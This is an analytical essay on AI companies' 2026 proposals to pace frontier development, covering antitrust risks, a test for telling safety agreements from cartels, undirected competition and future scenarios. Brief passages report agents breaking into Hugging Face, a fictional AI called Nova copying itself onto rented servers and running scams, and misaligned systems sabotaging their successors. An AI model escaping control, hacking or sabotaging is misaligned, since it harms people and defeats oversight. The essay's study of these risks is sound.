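2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

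The legal problem arises when companies in democratic countries coordinate with each other. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, and global coordination is a matter for governments. Holland & Knight lists what coordination between companies might limit, such as the computing power they use for training and their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei recognised the problem and suggested that the government mediate or, failing that, "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

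### Buist v. Anthropic

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

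On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four paying subscribers to AI services filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want triple damages and an injunction.

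According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. In their view, competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" even if the concerns are real. The Supreme Court took essentially the same position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

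The plaintiffs seem to have a stronger case on the law than on the facts. Altman replied to the essay that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", which doesn't commit OpenAI to any speed, date or limit. Companies that have just watched a rival lose control of its agents might well slow down for their own reasons. The weeks of joint work look worse for the defendants, but the companies could have spent that time on testing standards and incident reports. To win, the plaintiffs would need to show that the companies agreed to hold something back and that subscribers lost money as a result.

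A conditional promise raises a similar difficulty. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company might mean this as an honest statement of its own plans, but its rivals could also read it as an invitation to coordinate.

Even if a lawsuit fails, the companies' lawyers will probably advise executives to say less in public. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the companies are coordinating on safety or on something else.

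### A standards authority without a government

In July, Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

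On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

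According to 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The organisers hadn't decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. They expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, though these companies could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Reports conflict on whether the companies have since formally launched the authority.

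The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The later White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about standards. But official encouragement is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme.

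The FINRA model does not solve the problem either. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Courts have shielded some securities industry rules from antitrust law largely because the commission supervises them. An AI authority with no agency above it would lack both this antitrust protection and the public control that justifies it.

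### The proposals of November

By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes further conditions: states should mostly remain free to set stricter rules, and companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

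A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem because AI companies bound by the same law wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards on superintelligence. One is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

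OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns higher probabilities to the correct words. It is 8 if the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, and 4 if the probability is one in four. The measure is precise, takes little compute, and gives a number even for models that get full marks on ordinary tests.

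But perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for common rules. The result depends on the text, so companies would have to use the same passages and keep them out of their training data. They would also need to correct for differences in how models split words into pieces. And perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reasoning longer before it answers, or from using tools, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build much more capable agents.

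### Who needs an exemption

The companies have a good argument that they can't solve the problem individually, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Legislation would treat them all equally, but Amodei writes that "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A narrow waiver would let competitors discuss the most urgent dangers in the meantime.

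Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The combination is worse than either part alone. If the leading companies stop competing with one another, their high profits normally attract newcomers, who drive prices back down. If heavy regulation makes it hard for new companies to enter, the existing ones still have to compete. With both an exemption and costly regulation, the leaders face no pressure from newcomers or from one another.

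Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. On this view, a company with doubts about a model should hold it back and needs nobody's permission to do so. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern.

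Khan and Kanter are convincing about most of what companies need to discuss, such as attacks, test methods and incidents, but less so about pace. The duty to sell a safe product doesn't remove the pressure to release it early, and liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A start-up worth $1 billion has far too little to lose if an accident could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

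Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw. The same expert objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, since they could then trade it off against any other political goal.

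Some critics think the companies want a cartel. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, used that word about the dominant American developers in September. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those developers set them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the proposed rules, and that open models may be the biggest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. The leading company has the most to gain if every company keeps its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

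People who make this criticism can still want stricter rules, and many would prefer the government to write them. One of the Chamber's experts recommends regulating AI before harm occurs because developers have shown that they lack the right incentives. Officials can compel companies that refuse to join, and voters can eventually remove the officials' superiors, neither of which is possible with a voluntary authority. Government participation still doesn't guarantee good rules, since a regulator can end up serving the industry.

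### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

The legal cases and the incentives of the companies suggest five questions to ask about any agreement:

| | Safety agreement | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies it? | Outsiders, who report only whether each company complies | The members, who learn each other's plans |
| Who may join? | Any developer, on published terms | Companies that the founders invite |
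| What does it cover? | Particular hazards | Prices, customers or progress in general |
| When does it end? | On a fixed date, unless outsiders renew it | When it stops paying |
| What is public? | The terms, the evidence and any breaches | Nothing, or only signals to rivals |

Verification alone doesn't distinguish safety agreements from cartels, because cartels also need to catch members who cheat. Some have used trade associations to collect their members' sales figures. The difference depends on who receives the information. An evaluator helps customers by publishing a company's failed test result, but it would help rivals coordinate by telling them when the company's next model is due.

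One test of whether a safety agreement covers only hazards is whether a company that solves the problem early can release its model without waiting for the others. Suppose the concern is that models help amateurs build biological weapons. If the rule is that a model must refuse such requests reliably, a company with a good safeguard can release its model at once, so all companies have a reason to invest in safeguards. If the rule is that nobody may release a model before July, a company with a good safeguard must wait as long as one without. The second rule might still be necessary when nobody knows how to test for the danger, but it looks much more like a restriction of output.

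A public record helps prevent collusion but is not enough. In the early 1990s the Justice Department accused US airlines of using a shared fare database to signal planned price rises to each other. Everyone could see the fares, but the messages were useful mainly to competitors. AI companies should therefore disclose incidents and test results rather than future release plans.

No single feature proves that an agreement is a cartel. Companies may have good reason to keep the details of a biological test secret, and a new body has to start with a few members. But an agreement that limits progress in general, admits only invited companies and leaves verification to its members would be very hard to defend.

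### Applying the test to the 2026 proposals

Embedded evaluators do well, because each company can admit them separately and they don't limit anyone's output. The main doubt is whether they are independent and see enough. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An average of $200 million a year would give Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. Funding evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies, and having a public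 body choose them, would weaken this incentive.

A voluntary limit on the pace of progress is the worst option, even with outside verification, because it would restrict what the companies compete on most and bind only those that chose to join. Amodei's proposed law could set a similar limit with much less danger of a cartel, since it would also apply to companies that had not agreed to it and a legislature would debate it in public. It could still favour large companies if compliance were expensive.

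The Standards Authority is harder to judge. Its planned subjects, such as tests, incident reports and auditors, mostly concern hazards. But three competing companies are designing it without government involvement, and they haven't settled who else may join. They would strongly influence which models need evaluation and which auditors qualify. The plan would look much better if open-model developers and independent experts had votes on the standards and any company could appeal to a public agency.

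Of OpenAI's two principles, the safeguard thresholds target hazards, because a developer that meets them can continue. The other principle, a limit on AI's intelligence relative to people, would apply even to a developer whose AI was perfectly aligned. OpenAI defends the limit by arguing that AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. If so, capability is itself the hazard and the limit is justified. But a court would see competitors agreeing to cap the quality of their products, so this limit in particular needs government backing. OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but its proposal doesn't name a body to verify compliance or a procedure for changing the limits.

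### How a safety agreement could itself cause lock-in

A general speed limit can protect the current leaders by lengthening their leads, while a pause at a capability threshold can let followers catch up. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If both halve their speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If instead everyone has to stop at a capability threshold for six months, the follower catches up after four. The follower loses this advantage if it then waits a long time for approval, perhaps because the few certified auditors are busy with larger clients.

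The Standards Authority could become hard to replace even if companies were free to leave. Insurers might require its certificates, hospitals might refuse to buy models without them, and Congress might copy its standards into law to save time. A measure like perplexity could be hard to replace too, because companies with years of comparable figures will be reluctant to adopt a better measure that makes those figures useless.

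A lasting limit on superintelligence might be worth having, because it could preserve people's ability to change their minds about everything else. But enforcing it worldwide would probably require close monitoring of large data centres, which would give whoever did the monitoring a great deal of power. An expiry date would also be riskier for this limit than for an ordinary rule, because if the limit lapsed during a political deadlock, a company could build an uncontrollable system before the legislature could renew it. It would be safer to keep the limit in force until a public body had reviewed it, and to put the expiry date on the enforcer's powers instead.

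Antitrust exemptions can last a long time too. In 1922 the Supreme Court decided that the Sherman Act didn't apply to professional baseball. Fifty years later the Court called the exemption an anomaly but kept it, partly because baseball had come to rely on it and Congress could change it. In 1998 Congress removed the exemption for the employment of major-league players but kept much of the rest.

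## Outcomes of competition that nobody chooses

If AI companies can't agree to slow down and no government makes them, they will go on competing. Competition could lock in an outcome even if no company or ruler stays dominant for long. Undirected competition is rivalry that pushes the world in a direction almost no participant would have chosen. For example, a bank may replace its loan officers with AI only because other banks have, and its government may allow this only because other governments do. Nobody is in charge of undirected competition, so voters can't end it by removing a president, and a court can't end it by breaking up a monopoly.

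### Four accounts of the problem

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) disputes the idea that evolution tends to produce better forms of life. In an economy of minds that can be copied and edited, a love of music or play might waste working time, and minds without such hobbies would multiply faster. In the worst case, the successful minds wouldn't be conscious, and a very advanced economy would continue with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which traits help a mind to multiply.

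Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, uses the term "military–economic adaptationism" for his explanation of why groups adopt technologies they may not want. Most groups can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Some historians object that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe replied in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

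Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses the term "value erosion" for the effect of this pressure on the things people care about. Developers in a race are tempted to neglect safety because it slows them down. They are similarly tempted to neglect any other value that reduces their competitive performance. Dafoe suggests privacy and relative equality as present-day examples. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a recent model in which, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors can make a race riskier. Both models assume that being first is enormously valuable.

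In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could stop undirected competition from shaping the world. He calls a world shaped this way an "evolutionary future", which needn't be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

The main historical example is farming. It fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

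*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a nearer-term version of this worry. As Jedlička summarises it, AI first replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working mechanism for democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any AI system having to seize power, and people can't effectively reverse the change.

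Either of these accounts could come true without the other. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people alive now will lose their influence, while Bostrom worried about which kinds of mind will exist. People might lose their influence long before evolution produced any strange new minds, or they might keep it and still let competition erode their privacy.

### How selection works

Suppose that two groups of companies start with equal capital, and both earn 30 per cent a year on it. The first group reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent a year. The second spends a third of its earnings on a cause, such as keeping staff whom AI could replace, and grows by 20 per cent. After t years, the first group's share of the total is

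1 / (1 + (1.2 / 1.3)^t)

| Years | Share of the group that reinvests everything |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.97% |

After 50 years, the second group has about 9,100 times the capital it started with and nobody has attacked it, so its members may think they are doing well. Its relative decline matters only where the groups' relative size affects the outcome, for example when both bid for the same land and electricity or seek the same politician's attention.

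A smaller sacrifice makes selection much slower. If the cause lowers growth by one percentage point instead of ten, the first group's share is only about 60 per cent after 50 years and takes some 500 years to reach 98 per cent. The growth rates are invented, and real companies rarely grow by even 20 per cent a year for long. The example also assumes that the cause brings in no business.

### Lock-in without anything staying fixed

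In this example, an observer can be fairly sure that the leading company in year 50 will spend nothing on causes, even though nobody can predict which company it will be. As in the endless competition Karnofsky described, the result can be locked in even while the leading companies keep changing.

The result would be locked in once there was no longer a realistic chance to change the growth rates. The second group can press for a rule that binds everyone while it has half the capital, but it will struggle to be heard once its share falls to 2 per cent.

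However, the forecast holds only while the same behaviour remains advantageous. If the advantage reversed after 20 years, so that the second group grew by 30 per cent and the first by 20, they would be equal again in year 40. Assadi thinks something like this has protected modern societies, because technology has changed too quickly for selection to finish. An institution that suits one level of technology may be useless at the next. Fast AI progress might therefore keep the outcome open for a while. The danger would be greatest once technology stopped changing, when the same practices could stay advantageous indefinitely.

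Competition can also shape the future after it ends. If it has changed what the most powerful actors want, they may later get a chance to choose the future deliberately and choose according to their new values.

### Losing the means to object

People would be unable to reverse the result only if they lost their leverage over institutions. They have that leverage because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need them as staff and customers. A general strike stops most of the economy if workers earn 60 per cent of a country's income, but if AI has cut their share to 5 per cent, the government can wait until the strikers can no longer afford food.

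Losing one kind of influence makes it easier to lose the others. People without wages can buy less, so companies respond less to what they want. They may then live on public payments and so depend on the government they are supposed to hold to account. They would still have votes, but those votes would give them less influence if AI systems ran the ministries and wrote most of what voters read.

If everyone owned a decent stake in the AI economy, people could lose their jobs and keep much of their economic influence, because shareholders have an income whether or not anyone needs their work. But a small minority owns most of the shares today, and laissez-faire governance would do nothing to spread them more widely.

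The evidence for the first step, in which AI replaces workers, is better than the evidence for the rest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The report also cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which the prices customers pay for a given test score fell even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

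An employer has no reason to replace an accountant who costs $80,000 a year with an AI system that does the same job for $1 million. But if the system's cost falls fourfold each year, it will be $62,500 after two years and about $1,000 after five. An employer who keeps the accountant out of loyalty would then be paying about eighty times as much as a rival that uses the system. Genewein and colleagues add that tasks which still need people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

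They also say costs might fall more slowly in practice, because more advanced systems may need much more computing power, and both sides in a contest such as cyber-defence may have to keep buying the best. In any case, cheap AI would tempt employers to replace people, but that doesn't show that a democracy would let people lose their political influence once it no longer needed them.

### Three ways to stop selection

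Assadi considers three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. Strong coordination among many states or companies could do the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and still survive.

People have coordinated like this on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the system themselves, and a boat in the wrong spot was easy to see. A secret AI training run is harder to detect because it looks like any other work in a data centre.

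Inspection software could help, if both sides trusted it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write inspection software that looked honest but secretly cheated on a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Companies that built a monitoring system together would have to worry about the same trick.

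Another proposal, originally made for climate treaties, is to have each party deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it cheats. This should work when the gain from cheating is smaller than the deposit, but a company that expected to win the AI race outright by cheating would be willing to lose almost any deposit.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate far better than people do, because they could show each other their code and commit themselves in advance. Assadi doubts this because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may be about as informative as looking at a brain.

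Natural defences have protected unusual ways of life before. The Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. AI companies that sell to the same customers have no such barrier between them. The expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, but only in tens of billions of years, which is too late to protect companies competing now.

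A world government is the most straightforward remedy but probably the most dangerous, because a tyrannical one would have no rivals outside it. Assadi therefore thinks coordination among many parties may be more promising.

The three conditions also give a lower bound on the probability of an unchosen future:

P(undirected competition) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

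Each probability after the first assumes that the previous conditions have failed. Multiplying probabilities of 70, 60 and 50 per cent gives a lower bound of 21 per cent. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. But the bound can be small without such confidence, since a 78 per cent chance of each condition holding lowers it to about 1 per cent. The true probability could still be well above the bound, because a world government might exist and leave competition alone.

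### Whether every goal can compete equally well

The bound also assumes that only those three conditions could stop selection. But selection might not favour any particular goal, because an AI system with almost any goal could work out that it should gather resources first and use them later.

In the example with two groups, the second could reinvest everything for 50 years before spending on its cause. It would keep half of the total capital and have about 55 times as much as if it had started spending immediately. If every group did this, competition would select against impatience without favoring any particular goal. AI systems might be good at waiting, since resets could keep their goals from drifting.

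This is a good reply to the claim that only greed can survive, but the waiting has to end eventually. If groups are still competing then, the first to spend starts to fall behind. Assadi therefore expects the strategy to work if a period of strong defensive advantage arrives later.

The more serious weakness is that people can't postpone acting on some values. A company can delay a donation for 50 years, but it can't delay treating this year's staff decently or letting people check the decisions its AI makes today. Patience can therefore protect views about how to use wealth, but it does much less to protect standards for how to earn it. Human control over AI is one of these standards if checking slows a company down, and gradual disempowerment is mainly about losing that control.

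### What states, customers and voters can do

States often restrain competition. If a law made both groups of companies spend a third of their earnings on the cause, both would grow by 20 per cent and each would keep half of the total. The law would stop selection within the country without a world government or any agreement between the companies. Under laissez-faire governance, states give up this remedy, which is the main reason to expect more undirected competition.

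The difficulty is that foreign companies outside the law's reach could still grow by 30 per cent. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when competition among states is stronger. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the pressure varies with the international situation, and a government with no dangerous rival has more room to resist pressure to speed up adoption.

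Countries also keep many rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many governments restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Rich countries can keep such rules because they produce far more than people need to survive. If growth eventually stopped while the population kept rising, perhaps because digital minds could copy themselves, that surplus could disappear.

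Customers can change the growth rates too. If people prefer to buy from companies that protect their privacy, protecting it may pay for itself, and then selection favours it. This works only for things that customers can observe and will pay for, and customers have influence in proportion to their spending. So someone who loses her job to AI has less influence over AI companies when she has most reason to want it.

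Voters can object even without money. Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance. He expects people to react to the prospect of very powerful AI before it arrives, and he calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity". He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they decide to use it.

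Dafoe accepts that people make choices. He thinks close studies of inventors and users can explain the bicycle's design but are poor at explaining trends that last centuries. A campaign that stops one company from automating its offices may send customers to a competitor that automates. Opposition has a better chance if it produces a rule for all competitors, and people can demand such a rule much more effectively while employers and governments still need them.

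## Which futures become more or less likely

Fast AI progress and light regulation could lead to several futures. Most of them differ in whether one actor, such as a company or a state, gains a decisive lead and whether the leading AI companies coordinate.

| | The companies don't coordinate | The companies coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| One actor gains a decisive lead | One dominant company or state | A joint order run by a few |
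| Nobody gains a decisive lead | Undirected competition | A plural order |

In a joint order, the leading company governs with other top companies, perhaps because it needs their chips or because a government has put them all into one project. In a plural order, several powers adapt to one another and none can overpower the rest. A plural order could be revisable, meaning that voters can change the rules and new companies can enter, or it could be a cartel.

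Any of these futures could end early if a state takes control of AI development after a crisis or if AI systems escape human control.

### An illustration with invented odds

Three beliefs are enough to give each of the four futures a probability. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance of a decisive lead. If there is one, the companies coordinate 20 per cent of the time, because a company that can beat its rivals has little reason to bargain with them. If there isn't, they coordinate 40 per cent of the time. The chance of one dominant company or state is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, and the other futures follow in the same way. The lower rows raise one belief at a time by 20 percentage points:

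| | One dominant actor | Joint order | Undirected competition | Plural order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 24% | 6% | 42% | 28% |
| Decisive lead: 50%, not 30% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Coordination with a lead: 40%, not 20% | 18% | 12% | 42% | 28% |
| Coordination without a lead: 60%, not 40% | 24% | 6% | 28% | 42% |

Changing the belief about a decisive lead moves 20 points of probability between futures. Changing the chance of coordination moves 14 points if nobody has a decisive lead and 6 if somebody does. For changes of equal size, the belief about the lead always matters at least as much as the other two, whatever the starting numbers. But for someone who cares mainly about undirected competition, coordination is the better place to start, because that future loses 14 points in the last row and 12 when a lead becomes more likely.

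Faster progress would probably change two of these beliefs, by making a decisive lead more likely and agreements between rivals harder to keep. If the chance of a lead rose to 50 per cent and the chance of coordination without a lead fell to 20 per cent, the chance of a plural order would drop from 28 to 10 per cent. One dominant actor and undirected competition would each have a 40 per cent chance. If half of all plural orders turned out to be cartels, the chance of a plural order that people could revise would be only 5 per cent.

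These figures are not a forecast. Raising or lowering each belief has to be justified by arguments about how speed and light regulation affect each future, and the two don't always change its likelihood in the same direction.

### One dominant company or state

This future becomes more likely if AI progress accelerates, but not if progress is fast and steady. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare.

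Light regulation makes a dominant company more likely, since the company doesn't have to tell officials what its internal models can do. Its effect on the chance of a dominant state is less clear. A government with few AI rules probably has few officials who understand the technology, so it would struggle to run a frontier project. But it could let its companies race ahead and take them over later.

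The main reason to doubt this future is that rivals would try to prevent it. Chan and colleagues think the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A threat to bomb data centres might stop the leader but might also start a war. Chan and colleagues also point out that capabilities spread, and that progress in fields where defence is easier than attack could make the balance of power more stable.

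In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill doesn't expect a global dictator to later give up power or think hard about their values, though he allows that either could happen. People who fight their way to sole power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of compromise between people with different moral views.

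### A joint order run by a few

A leader might share power while it still needs something from the others. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example in its "Arms race" scenario. America's leading AI company wants to be the government's only partner in a secret project, but the president brings in all three leading companies because that will be faster. Only 200 trusted employees and officials know about the project.

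Rapid progress can strengthen or weaken rivals' bargaining position. A leader in a hurry wants its rivals' researchers and computing power, but it no longer needs them if it pulls far enough ahead. The best time for rivals to bargain for a share is therefore probably early in an acceleration.

Light regulation probably makes a joint order less likely until something alarms the government. The scenario suggests that a joint order is more likely to come from a strong state than from a weak one, because only a government can require competitors to pool their resources. However, light regulation would make a joint order more likely if it let leading companies merge or buy large stakes in one another.

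### Undirected competition

Fast progress leaves less time to negotiate agreements and increases the pressure to adopt AI, since a company that waits a year gives up more than it would if AI improved slowly. In the Centre's "Take-off" scenario, companies that adopt the best systems in 2029 quickly outpace the rest. By 2030, without anyone having ordered it, AI runs entire organisations and the people nominally in charge mostly approve its recommendations.

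Light regulation has its clearest effect here, because it does without the laws that could bind all competitors in a country at once.

The best counterargument is that competition keeps societies changeable. Forethought's essay lists rivalry between people, companies, countries and ideologies among the reasons history keeps changing, and counts the end of that rivalry as a possible cause of lock-in. Competition can spread better practices as well as bad ones. This argument is convincing for products that customers can compare and abandon, but much less so when a practice is profitable because someone else bears the harm. A better practice would then need a law to help it spread.

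This future also looks different if AI progress stalls. In "A bright winter", one of the Centre's endings, the largest training run yet brings only modest gains, investors lose interest, and cheap open models spread widely. The companies compete without coordinating, and most people have time to adapt. So the worry is competition that forces changes faster than anyone can judge them, rather than competition between AI companies in itself.

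### A plural order

Faster AI progress makes companies want an agreement more but also makes it harder for them to keep one. In the invented odds above, the second effect was larger, which is plausible only if at least one company thinks it could win outright.

Light regulation may affect what kind of plural order emerges more than whether one emerges. If no public authority enforces agreements, only those that benefit their members will last. Companies profit from a price agreement from the first month, but they benefit from an agreement to slow down mainly if it prevents an accident, which might never have happened anyway. Companies left to themselves are therefore more likely to form a cartel than a revisable order.

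But regulation can produce a cartel too, as in the Centre's "Silicon blackmail" ending. The American president bars cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, and claims the ban also applies abroad. Five American companies come to dominate the market, and rumours spread that they have quietly divided it up. When European regulators get stricter, two of the companies suspend their services in Europe. The other three later hint that they might leave too, and Europe has nothing to replace them with.

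In the companion ending, "The agent economy", the United States also restricts large open models, but a European company builds a competitive one. One American company carries out its threat to leave the European Union, and the other four stay. The two endings differ in whether customers have an alternative, which matters under both strict and light regulation.

A third ending, "Licensed utopia", is closer to a revisable order. An international treaty lets private companies develop models up to a capability threshold, which the member countries review every year and can raise by a supermajority. Licensed companies accept audits and pay a 25 per cent tax on AI. The economy does very well, but only a few companies obtain licences. After a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model, the members temporarily suspend new licences, which incidentally protects existing licence holders.

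### State control and escaped AI

A crisis could lead a state to take over AI development from any of the four starting points. Rapid AI progress makes a crisis more likely, because some dangers grow faster than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Light regulation leaves more of these dangers unchecked and gives a frightened government few options between doing nothing and taking over.

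The Centre for Future Generations suspects that serious international cooperation may become possible only after such incidents. In its "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI model called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. Within weeks, AI safety tops diplomatic agendas and the US president asks American companies to pause further deployments. Governments soon meet in Washington to fund joint research.

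In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a year before the fictional incident, but President Trump rejected a slowdown two months later, and federal safety rules for frontier models are still voluntary. This is some evidence that a frightening incident is not enough to make the government intervene, though an attack that killed people might well lead to a different response.

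State control wouldn't necessarily settle these two questions, since they would arise again about states instead of companies. In "Unstable pause", the United States and China agree to keep their most capable models off the market. In 2031 an American president allows a twelve-month trial for government-approved research, and China starts its own trial within days.

AI systems could also escape human control from any starting point. Chan and colleagues argue that people who do less of the research will have fewer opportunities to notice problems and will gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Misaligned systems could then sabotage their successors. Rapid progress increases the risk by leaving less time for testing, and under light regulation nobody has to show that safeguards work before using a model internally.

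The strongest reply is that regulation can't require a solution that nobody has found. A careful company that obeys every rule could still lose control of its AI, and so could a government project with no competitors. But rules could at least make companies stop when they can't show that a system is safe, which is when competition pushes them to continue.

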